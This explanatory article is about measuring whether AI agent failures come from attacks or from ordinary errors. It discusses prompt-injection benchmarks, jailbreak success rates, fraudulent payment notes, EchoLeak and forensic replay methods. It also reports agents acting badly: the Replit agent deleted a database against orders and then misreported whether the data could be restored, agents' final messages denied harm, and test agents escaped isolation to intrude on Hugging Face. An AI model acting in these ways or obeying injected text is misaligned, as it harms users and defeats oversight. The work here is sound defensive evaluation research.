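WebTrap Farm also includes "naive" versions of its web attacks, which contain no injected instruction or persuasive wording. These were about as dangerous as the rest. With SeeAct, another of the six harnesses, the agent took the unsafe action in 50.00% of the naive prompt-injection tasks and 49.37% of those with explicit instructions. On deceptive pages, the text-based version of Browser Use failed in 41.27% of naive cases and 36.30% of the others. The attacker's words seem to have added little in these cases, but neither gap is firm evidence that attacks work better without them, because only about a fifth of the prompt-injection tasks were naive.

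After reading the logs, Wu and colleagues suggest that phrases like "ignore previous instruction" sometimes alert the model, while a page without them gives no such warning. They call the result a "harness-intrinsic vulnerability" because the harness does not check whether an action is necessary for the user's goal.

The naive pages still contain something that does not belong there, so we cannot conclude from them that half of SeeAct's failures under attack, or even all of them, are ordinary errors. For example, one page is a form for choosing university courses, with a credit card field that somebody added to see whether the agent would fill it in. A thief could do the same, and a phishing page does not need to include an argument for filling in the field. By the causal definition, a card number lost in this way is an adversarially induced failure, whether or not the page contains any attack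 text.

The naive condition therefore controls for wording but not for the presence of an attacker. A control for the attacker would use the same form without the card field, so that the agent could not give away a card number. For downloads and permissions, the ordinary error rate may be above zero, because honest websites also offer unnecessary files and ask for permissions they do not need. Estimating that rate requires knowing how often agents meet such pages in normal use. WebTrap Farm spreads its tasks evenly over types of attack, so its mix of pages does not resemble normal browsing.

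An ordinary error can also help an attack succeed. Wu and colleagues describe a run in which Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. The agent recognised the field as risky and left it empty, but did not notice that the form had gone through and filled in the whole form again several times. On later attempts it dismissed the field as irrelevant, and finally it decided that the number was necessary and entered it. Removing either the deceptive field or the agent's failure to recognise that it had finished would probably have prevented the loss.

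### Asking again without a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of wording a harmful request so that a chat model answers it instead of refusing. Nguyen and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain just by repeating requests to Llama 2-7B, and they also tested eight jailbreaks on the same 50 requests. Comparing the two experiments shows how much of a jailbreak's success comes from its wording and how much from the number of tries.

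The best of the eight jailbreaks, DeepInception, wraps the request in a science-fiction story. With one answer per request, it succeeded on 30% of the requests, according to a judge model. Repeating the unchanged requests 100 times succeeded on 50%. An informal check by hand put that second figure nearer 42%, while a different automatic classifier put it at 80%. By any of these measures, plain repetition beat every jailbreak on this model, but the comparison favors repetition because the jailbreaks produced only 1 to 25 answers per request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sampling as many answers to the unchanged request as the attack produces, but they did not run that comparison for attacks with several answers.

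For DeepInception, which used a single answer in the main test, the single-answer results are already a matched control.

| Model | Unchanged request, one answer | DeepInception, one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0% | 30% |
| Vicuna-7B | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 50% |

On Llama 2 and Qwen3, the story accounted for the jailbreak's success. On Vicuna, it raised the success rate from 24% to 32%, a difference of only 8 points, or 4 requests out of 50, so the 32% alone would overstate the jailbreak's effect. When DeepInception had five answers per request on Vicuna, its success rate rose to 66%. With a single-answer rate of 24%, five independent answers to the unchanged requests would succeed on at most 75% of them. Without a control that also used five answers per request, we can't tell whether the story helped in the longer test.

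Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, came closer to matching the number of attempts. An earlier study had given each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but tried each unchanged request only once. On Llama 2 7B, the best jailbreak had an 88% success rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues also tried each unchanged request 50 times, they reached 83%, higher than most of the 17 jailbreaks.

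The five-point gap is unreliable because the two studies used different judges and because Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0 to vary the answers. They also point out that some of the "harmful" requests are not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering such a request is not a failure, with or without a jailbreak.

These experiments used small, old chat models. Someone who asks how to make a bomb is seeking a harmful answer even without a jailbreak, so the unchanged request, like the naive web pages, controls only for technique. The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be a plain email that says "please pay into this account", sent as many times as the fraudster's carefully worded one. If both work equally often, the company should worry less about clever wording and more about the agent accepting payment instructions from any sender.

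### How far the numbers carry

The controls show that the mixing can change which agent looks safer and by how much, but they don't give a general figure for its size. StakeBench covers one shop, and WebTrap Farm covers fixed attacks on controlled web pages, with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 that already have successors. A newer agent that gets lost less often would show a smaller gap than the one reported in StakeBench.

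There is some support from other kinds of agent. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) tested web attacks that pass through three coding agents. The agents let through 38 to 40 of 44 attack consequences. The difference came from failed execution, not from any agent refusing a malicious request. The agent that let through the fewest made similar mistakes on harmless tasks, of which it completed 76%. Its lower attack rate was therefore not a sign of better judgement, and a gap of two cases is too small to rank the agents.

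The largest distortion on record goes the other way and overstates how often attacks succeed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark for agents that read email, edit files and query databases. The benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task required the same tool. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs with a stricter rule that also checked what the agent had done with the tool, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. In 53 of the 56 runs originally counted as successes, the attacker had achieved nothing.

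The same benchmark had reported a 62.8% attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, but it had failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attacks, so the agent could not have obeyed those 39. In Shaw's corrected version, the model opened the planted content in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The attacks also did not adapt to the model. The audit covers a single benchmark, so it does not show how common such faults are.

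Suppose the company measures a 15% attack success rate for its purchasing agent in its own test. Adjusting that rate by the ratio from StakeBench's exposure test would give about 21%, by Agent-E's ratio about 24%, and by Shaw's ratio 0.8%. The company has no basis for choosing among these figures until it has checked how often its agent opens the fraudulent email, whether the agent could have made the payment, and what it does with the same invoice when nobody has tampered with it.

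## What test would separate the two?

The company can run all three checks in one experiment by giving the agent the same purchasing tasks in four versions. The experiment needs a harm that can happen with or without an attacker. For example, a supplier might have two accounts on file, its current one and an old one it no longer controls. The purchasing manager's order says only "the usual account", and the agent sometimes picks the old one by mistake. A fraudster who now controls the old account plants a note in the supplier's email thread, falsely saying the supplier is using it again. Any payment to the old account is a loss, and the company can't tell from the account number whether the note caused it.

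### Four versions of each task

| Version | What the agent finds | What the version measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | Only the genuine emails | How often the agent pays the old account without an attack |
| Harmless text | A note about holiday opening hours, as long as the fraudster's note and in the same place | Whether extra text alone makes mistakes more likely |
| Attack | The fraudster's note | How often the agent pays the old account under attack |
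| Direct request | The genuine emails and a clear order from the manager to pay the old account | Whether the agent can and will make this payment |

The difference between the attack runs and the clean runs is the total effect of the attack. Runs with harmless text make it possible to split this into the effects of having more to read and of the note's content. The attacker is responsible for both, since an attacker could send long, irrelevant emails just to make the agent lose track. The clean run is therefore the right baseline for attribution, while the run with harmless text helps explain how the attack works.

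Medical researchers often make a similar choice when they use a placebo in drug trials, because they usually don't want to measure the effect of a patient's impression of being treated (Höfler, 2005, *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*). Extra text can similarly affect a language model regardless of its content. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested learned advice for helping small models repair their code, and placebo versions did as well as the real advice or slightly better. The samples were too small to prove the two equivalent, but without the placebo the researchers might have credited the content.

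The direct request identifies agents that resist an attack only because they would not have acted for anyone. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded under the default prompt, but the agent had often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. Testers should record whether the agent made the payment, tried and failed, refused or asked for confirmation, so that nobody mistakes caution for inability. Shaw found that the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten trivial tool-use tasks, and called its security "unmeasurable" instead of crediting it for a low attack success rate.

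The harness should also log whether and when the agent opened the note. Shaw's harness requires an exact address for each planted text and rejects any test in which the ordinary task would not lead the agent there. Such a log can show a defense's effect when attack success rates do not, as in *SearchInject* (2026), a study of models that answer from search results. All 104 planted texts reached the top five results, and a filter then removed 83 of them. The researchers could not confirm a single hijacked answer even without the filter, so attack success rates alone would have shown no benefit from it.

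Testers should run the four versions in mixed order over the same period. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested whether warnings about faulty tool results help agents. Without warnings, one model completed 12 of 57 tasks in the first run and 17 of the same 57 in a repeat. With warnings, it completed 19 in the repeat, so comparing that result with the first run would have shown a gain of 7 tasks instead of 2.

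Two earlier studies contain parts of this design, but neither had all four versions. Wang and colleagues had clean runs for some of their shopping attacks, and the harmless twins in WebTrap Farm resemble direct requests.

### How much harm does the attack add?

Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the share of attack runs in which the agent pays the old account, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the share of clean runs in which it does so. Then:

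excess harm = *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>

attributable fraction = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>

Suppose the testers run each version 200 times, and the agent pays the old account in 60 attack runs and 20 clean runs. Then *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.30, *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.10 and the excess harm is 0.20, or 20 extra losses per 100 attacked orders. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the excess is:

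√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.039

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.20, from about 0.12 to 0.28. If the agent also pays the old account in 26 of the harmless-text runs, extra text accounts for an estimated 3 of the 20 percentage points and the content of the fraudster's note for the other 17.

The attributable fraction is 0.20/0.30, or two thirds. It is less certain than it looks, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 79%.

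### Did the attack cause two thirds of the losses?

We need further assumptions to conclude that the attack caused 40 of the 60 losses and that the other 20 would have happened anyway. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the "probability of necessity" as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. The attributable fraction, here 40/60, equals this probability under two assumptions.

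The first assumption is that nothing that affects the outcome also influences which runs contain the attack. Testers can ensure this by assigning the versions themselves. The second assumption, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity or "no prevention", is that the attack never prevents a failure that would otherwise occur.

The purchasing agent could easily violate monotonicity. A note about a change of account might make it suspicious enough to ask the manager which account to use, and so save it from a mistake it would have made on the clean order. The same test results are compatible with any amount of prevention:

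| Mistakes the attack prevents | Losses that would have happened anyway | Losses the attack caused | Share caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 10 of 20 | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 20 of 20 | 0 | 60 | 100% |

Without monotonicity, the share that the attack caused could be anywhere from two thirds to 100%. The excess harm is 40 losses per 200 runs in every row and does not depend on monotonicity, so testers should report it first.

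Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Causal models in epidemiology* describes Greenland and Robins's 1988 finding that the usual estimates tend to understate how much disease an exposure causes, mainly because they miss cases that the exposure only made happen sooner. Likewise, if an attack makes the agent misdirect a payment on Monday that it would otherwise have misdirected on Friday, the attack caused Monday's loss but did not increase the week's total.

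Courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk of a harm before they treat it as the cause. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is conservative, because a risk ratio above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) notes that a lower ratio does not prove that the probability is below one half. If an attack raises the loss rate from 10% to 18%, it caused at least 44% of the losses and may have caused all of them.

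Language models add another difficulty because the same clean task can end differently each time. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes a model of causation in which the real and imagined runs share some conditions but each has its own random noise. If every order carries the same 10% risk of loss in a clean run, then for any loss under attack there is a 90% chance that a clean run would have gone well, so the probability of causation is 90%. But if the agent always picks the old account on the same tenth of the orders, with or without an attack, the probability is 67%.

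Repeating each task helps to tell these cases apart, and information about the tasks can also narrow the limits. Suppose the attack raises the loss rate from 5% to 55% on half of the orders and lowers it from 15% to 5% on the rest, where the note contradicts the invoice and makes the agent more cautious. The average loss rate still rises from 10% to 30%. Applying the lower limit to each half separately shows that the attack caused at least 83% of the losses.

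The exposure log can lower the upper limit. If the agent never opened the note in 6 of the 60 losses, and nothing else about those runs had changed, the attack cannot have caused those 6, so it caused at most 90% of the losses. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) develops limits for causes that work through an intermediate step, as this attack works through the agent's reading of the note.

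### Three steps to a successful attack

For the fraudster to succeed, the agent has to read the note, adopt the fraudster's goal and complete the payment. The attack success rate is therefore a product:

ASR = *P*(exposure) × *P*(adoption, given exposure) × *P*(completion, given adoption)

| Agent | Exposure | Adoption | Completion | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
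| More capable agent | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The more capable agent reads more of the thread and makes fewer mistakes with the payment form, so its attack success rate more than doubles. Its susceptibility, the chance that it adopts the fraudster's goal after reading the note, stays at 50%. To bring the attack success rate back to 0.21, the developers would have to lower susceptibility to about 23%.

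*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind in coding agents that control physical equipment. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72% of episodes when it reasoned at low effort and in 94% at high effort. The model never refused a task, so the rise did not come from fewer refusals. However, these rates combine injections with openly harmful requests and other tests. The success rate for indirect injection varied only between 82% and 91% across all five model settings.

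Greater capability does not always have this effect. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) placed a hostile agent among several cooperating ones. Its success rate was higher against Llama 70B (82%) than against the smaller Llama 8B (68%), but much lower against Qwen3 (40%) than against the older Qwen2.5 (71%). Overall rates like these do not show whether adoption or completion changed.

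Testers can easily log exposure, but they need to define adoption. They might count the first step that serves only the fraudster, such as an attempt to select the old account. Since the agent sometimes selects that account by mistake, they should also count this step in the harmless-text runs. They can then compare the completion rate with the rate for the manager's direct requests. If the agent completes 95% of the direct requests but only 60% of the payments it starts after reading the fraudster's note, inability probably does not explain the gap, and the agent may have changed course after starting some payments.

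### Why not count only completed tasks?

Jin and colleagues report, alongside their main figure, an attack success rate over completed tasks only. This rate excludes every run in which the attack stopped the agent from finishing the user's task.

There can be many such runs. In *Prismata*, Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested pop-up attacks on a web agent that completed 29.9% of its tasks when it was not under attack.

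| Pop-up | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a shortcut | 11.2% | 63.9% |
| Says the task is already complete | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 0% | 100% |

The most successful attack left no completed tasks, so a success rate among completed tasks would not even exist.

Even when a success rate among completed tasks exists, it can rank attacks wrongly. Suppose two attacks each make the purchasing agent pay the old account in 60 of 200 runs, and the agent settles the invoice correctly in 120 of the others. Under the first attack, the agent stops after paying the old account, while under the second it also pays the supplier, which completes the task. The first attack therefore succeeds in 0 of 120 completed tasks (0%) and the second in 60 of 180 (33%), although the fraudster collects the same number of payments.

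Looking only at completed runs also biases the comparison with clean runs. If the attack mostly prevents difficult tasks from being completed, the completed attack runs will mostly be on easy tasks, while the completed clean runs will include more difficult ones, even though the testers assigned the versions at random. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) restricts an analysis of run-to-run variation to genuine attempts, which raises a similar problem, and reports the results both with and without the restriction.

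A better method is to choose the tasks before the attack begins. *AgentLSD* (2026), which tests how decoys affect AI security agents, first gives each model five trials of each challenge without decoys. If a model fails all five, a decoy cannot lower its success rate, so that pair of model and challenge cannot be used to measure the harm a decoy does.

Testers must use separate trials to select tasks and to measure the baseline. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, and testers keep only the tasks it solved in one clean run. Its clean success rate on those tasks appears to be 100%. It will solve about 60% of them in the next run, so an attack with no effect will seem to have lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points.

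Comparing only the runs in which the agent opened the note is safer, provided the fraudster's note and the harmless one look the same from outside. The agent cannot react to the content before reading it, so it should open the note about equally often in both versions. Testers can check this in the log.

### How many tasks and how many repeats?

One run per task is a weak basis for a comparison. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that the score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the pass. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this variation, because it changes the model's behaviour and may turn variation between runs of one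 question into variation between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

Repeats of one task are not independent evidence about the agent's performance on other tasks. The 200 runs per version might cover 200 different orders, or 40 orders run five times each. Miller recommends calculating standard errors from whole groups of related questions, and found that these could be three times as large as standard errors that treat every question as independent. Miller also recommends comparing results task by task, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

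For a paired test, Miller's formula gives the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (ω<sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/*K* + σ<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>/*K*) / δ<sup>2</sup>

Here *K* is the number of runs per task in each version. The variances σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> and σ<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup> measure how much the result for a single task varies from run to run, with and without the attack. The term ω<sup>2</sup> measures how much the true effect of the attack varies between tasks.

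Suppose the company adds a defence and wants to detect whether attacks still raise the loss rate from 10% to 15%. The table assumes that differences between tasks account for half of the variance in each version, and that the tasks' true loss rates in the two versions have a correlation of 0.5.

| Design | Tasks per version | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each version, one run each | 683 | 683 |
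| Same tasks in both versions, one run each | 515 | 515 |
| Same tasks in both versions, five runs each | 242 | 1,210 |

Pairing reduces the number of runs needed by about a quarter. Repeating tasks means testers have to write fewer of them but do more runs, so the best choice depends on whether writing or running tasks takes more resources. Under the same assumptions, the interval for the earlier excess of 0.20 would be about 0.13 to 0.27 with 200 paired tasks, but 0.10 to 0.30 with 40 tasks run five times each.

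Many security tests are too small for such comparisons. Shaw calculated that detecting even a drop in attack success from 60% to 35% would take 62 attack scenarios per condition, but had only 43.

### When the judge makes mistakes

In a simulated bank, a program can check where each payment went. Testers should use such checks wherever possible. When Nöther and colleagues compared two scoring methods on 100 runs, fixed rules agreed with human reviewers 98% of the time and a language-model judge only 80%. The judge often rejected successful attacks that differed slightly from the description, for example when an agent asked for payment information instead of credit card details.

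A judge's errors distort the measured excess harm even if its error rates are the same in every version. Suppose a judge detects 90% of real losses (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of harmless runs (its specificity). True loss rates of 30% and 10% would appear as 30.5% and 13.5%. The excess would shrink from 20 points to 17, and the attributable fraction from 67% to 56%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction:

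true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Testers estimate the sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have also labelled. The correction works badly for weak judges. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring agents that handle customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 95%, the denominator is 0.15, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of almost seven points in the corrected rate.

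*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that one set of labelled runs can be reused for several models only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. The judge's errors might also differ across the four versions, because the fraudster's note could mislead it, so testers should label some runs from each version. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, first counts the violations that a program can verify and uses a judge only for the remaining runs. It presents the corrected rates as a check on the main results.

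### Choosing the attacker

The four versions measure the effect of the attacks the testers tried. If the fraudster's note is crude, the excess harm may be close to zero even for an agent that a better note would fool. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapting the injections raised the share of tasks on which they succeeded from 0.5% to 65% against GPT-5.5 and from 2% to 31% against Sonnet 5.

The test therefore needs an adaptive attacker with a declared budget. For the purchasing agent, the testers might specify an outsider who can copy any published attack, cannot see the agent's instructions, learns only whether the money arrived, and may send 64 emails per order. They should also state the attacker's goal. Adapted attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks when the goal was only to change its answer, but on 8% when the agent had to change something in an application, as making a payment does.

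Extra attempts also make it more likely that an ordinary error will be mistaken for a successful attack. At a 10% error rate, 64 independent clean runs have a 99.9% chance of including at least one payment to the old account. If the search stops at the first such payment, the attacker will seem to succeed on almost every order even if the notes have no effect.

Testers can let the attacker develop a note within the budget, then freeze it and rerun all four versions, using a new harmless text of the same length. This measures how well the final note works on a single try. To measure the risk from the whole campaign, testers can instead give the clean version the same number of attempts and compare the shares of orders with at least one loss. Either result applies only to the declared attacker, and someone with more attempts or a better idea may do more harm.

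## Can a failure in operation be traced to an attacker?

Testers know which emails they planted, but when an agent is in operation, the company may learn only that a supplier has not received its money. Suppose the purchasing agent has sent $40,000 to the supplier's old account, and the email thread contains a note saying the supplier is using that account again. The company needs to find out whether the note caused the payment and whether a fraudster wrote it.

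The answers determine what the company does next. If the agent made a mistake, the company adds one failure to its count for the year and adjusts its estimate of the error rate, which changes little if there are already 100 wrong payments a year. A fraud is almost no evidence about the error rate, but the same note may be in other email threads and other companies' inboxes. The company should block the account, search its mail, warn the supplier and fix whatever let the note through. If it files the fraud as an error, anyone who has the note can use it again. Filing an error as a fraud sends the company looking for victims who do not exist and makes the agent seem more reliable than it is.

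### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the useful evidence into activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. To investigate the wrong payment, the company needs the text the agent read, as the model received it, because an email program may not display white one-pixel type. It also needs the tool calls with their arguments and results, and the versions of the model, its instructions and the harness. If the developer has since replaced the model, replaying the run will show how a different agent behaves. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also recommends tracking the tools' authentication tokens, which help establish whose permissions the agent was using.

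An agent's log can show that the agent read the note but not who wrote it. To find the author, the company has to examine the email's routing data and phone the supplier on a number it already had.

The agent's own account of a failure is poor evidence. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a project that rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents offline and ran current models on them. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. News reports can mislead too. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

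Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, describe a case in which an ordinary log only partly explained a failure. GPT-Researcher, a program that writes reports from web pages and the user's documents, had produced an incorrect report. The model might have invented the facts, or somebody might have manipulated a web page or one of the documents. The log of the program's plan and the pages it visited ruled out invention and manipulated pages. But it could not show which function call had brought in the poisoned document, which left the analyst with 1,518 candidates in the source code.

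Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that follows data through the source code and narrows the candidate entry points to one. It found the right entry point in all eight incidents they tried, on five applications. All eight were attacks, so the result does not show what the tool would do with an honest mistake. Origin is also meant for programs whose code fixes the order of the steps, but in the purchasing agent the model chooses the order.

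A company with a long log may want to use a language model to read it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) warns that text planted in evidence can manipulate the investigator's model. The fraudster's note would be part of the evidence here, and if it manipulated the first model, it might also manipulate the one reading the log.

### Replaying the run without the note

The investigator can restart the agent from the point just before it read the note and let it continue, sometimes with the note and sometimes without it. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, reruns an agent's decisions in a similar way while the agent is still working.

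A single replay is weak evidence of whether the note caused the wrong payment. Suppose the company removes the note and the agent pays the right account. If the note had raised the risk of a wrong payment from 10% to 30%, this would happen 90% of the time. If this invoice carried a 30% risk with or without the note, it would still happen 70% of the time, so the result barely favours the first explanation.

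Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that hosted models still vary, because of rounding and the way providers process requests in batches. Shah therefore compares the distribution of outcomes over many replays. The number of replays the company needs depends on how much difference the note makes:

| Wrong payments with the note | Wrong payments without it | Replays of each version |
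|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5 |
| 30% | 10% | about 60 |
| 1% | 0.1% | roughly 1,000 |

If the note made no difference, five failures in five replays with the note and none in five without it would be a 1-in-252 coincidence. The other rows give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The original failure should not count as one of the replays, since the company is investigating that run only because it failed.

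Even a clear difference in loss rates gives only a probability that the note caused this particular loss. If the rate is 30% with the note and 10% without it, that probability is at least two thirds, by the same reasoning as for the attributable fraction in a test.

Some evidence suggests that failures tend to recur. Wang and colleagues returned to the first harmful step in each of 208 harmful runs and had the same model choose again five times. They classed only 14 of the runs as rare slips, in which the model repeated the harm in fewer than three of the five tries. But these runs came from environments built around a known hazard, and an error such as a misread digit may be much harder to reproduce.

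Replay can show that a text mattered, but the company still has to find out who wrote it and why. In the same experiment, removing text that an attacker had written at least halved the rate of harm in 13 of the 208 runs, and removing a third party's text had the same effect in 21 runs with no attacker. If the purchasing agent had obeyed a clerk's genuine request to another customer, deleting that request would also have prevented the payment. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) raises this problem for automatic guardrails, whose causal signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

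A replay also has to reproduce the agent's surroundings. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. With the documented settings, 42 of the 71 matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of this 26-run difference was in the printed output, and it fell to 4 runs when they compared only the databases and test results.

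Some systems can replay a run exactly by reusing the model's recorded answers, as *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes. This is a good way to establish what happened, but it cannot show what the agent would have done without the note, because removing the note changes the email and the model has to produce a new answer. Investigators also have to choose what to compare between runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that two runs can give the same final answer after different executions, or call the same tools and reach different decisions. For the purchasing agent, the relevant comparison is the account number in the payment order.

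### Finding the decisive step or passage

Language models do poorly when asked to read the log and name the step that caused the failure. Shah cites an accuracy of about 14% for the best such judges on Who&When, a benchmark for this task. The agent often goes wrong before the step that carries out the harm. When the purchasing agent submits the transfer, it may only be acting on a decision it made after reading the note.

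Shah's method restarts the run from each step in turn, letting the agent decide again and continue. Suppose restarting from the choice of account often saves the payment, but restarting from the transfer form never does. The choice of account was then the last point at which the agent could have avoided the loss. Earlier steps will also seem to matter, because restarting from them gives the agent another chance to choose the account. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which restarting has a clear effect.

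This fails when a loss needs two mistakes. Suppose the loss occurs only if the agent chooses the wrong account and also skips a check against the supplier file, and each mistake happens independently in 30% of fresh attempts. If the agent makes both decisions again, the risk falls from 100% to 9%, so the two mistakes together account for 91 percentage points. If it makes only one decision again, the risk falls to 30%, so each mistake appears to account for 70 points, and the two figures add up to 140.

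The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the 91 points between the two mistakes by averaging the effect of each. Holding one mistake fixed raises the risk from 9% to 30% (21 points) if the other decision is still open, and from 30% to 100% (70 points) if the other mistake is also held fixed. Each mistake therefore gets the average, 45.5 points. In an artificial example with a true total of 91 points, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two relevant steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases like this, where the right answer was known.

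Other methods look for the responsible passage instead of the responsible step. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights, internal numbers that control how much each part of the input contributes to the output. *AttriGuard* (2026) defends against injection by attributing tool calls to their causes. *TracLLM* (2025) treats tracing as forensic work after an attack, and its researchers planted malicious texts to check the program's output. Accuracy on planted texts does not carry over to a failure with no planted text, since these methods can also point to a passage written without malice that misled the agent.

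### Replit and EchoLeak

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze (a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software). The user had repeatedly told it not to make changes without permission. Nobody has reported that an attacker was involved. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then said restoring the data would not work, but the user managed to restore it. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced automatic separation of development and production databases.

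Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident in two versions. In one, the tests an agent would run after fixing a bug used the live database, and in the control they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the live database and in none of the 15 control runs. An ordinary task and tests that use the live database are therefore enough to explain the loss without an attacker. The researchers had neither Replit's logs nor the original model, so they cannot prove that this is what happened in 2025. Two commercial coding products asked for permission and deleted nothing in the same set-up, though each had only three runs.

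EchoLeak is an attack with a known method but no known victim. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that the attack got past several defences, including a filter for prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, but these scores don't measure how often anyone exploited it.

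GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record of the flaw, lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, so a customer who suspected a leak would have depended largely on Microsoft for evidence. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt EchoLeak, no model they tried leaked the data, and one, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the planted requests as attacks. The original demonstration used a different model and a real product, so this result does not cast doubt on it.

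### Flaws and attacks are different counts

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, keep flaws like EchoLeak apart from real losses. Their registry has 487 records:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that somebody reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
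| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If the company counted all the records, attacks would seem to outnumber ordinary failures by more than four to one. Among records with real harm, the numbers are close, with 97 attacks and 87 ordinary failures.

The balance is very different in ROGUE-AI's catalogue, where 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. This is partly because Wang and colleagues included only incidents in which the agent's own choice caused the harm. But even when Kumar and colleagues limit their registry to generative AI systems that acted themselves, 44 of the 81 harmful records are attacks in real use and 34 are failures without an attacker. The two teams also searched differently and applied different rules. The labels are uncertain too, since a model that relabelled ROGUE-AI's 72 incidents without seeing the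 original labels disagreed with them in 6 cases about whether there had been an attacker.

Kumar and colleagues warn that a registry's contents depend on who publishes, and that none of the counts in theirs is an estimate of how often agents fail. The purchasing company should not use either catalogue to guess whether its lost payment was fraud.

### When the agent oversteps on its own

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards. Agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

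Hugging Face could not have known from its logs that the intrusion came from OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI announced its involvement, reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, but wrote of an attacker and did not know which model was involved. The same incident was an outside intrusion for Hugging Face and a failure of its own agents for OpenAI.

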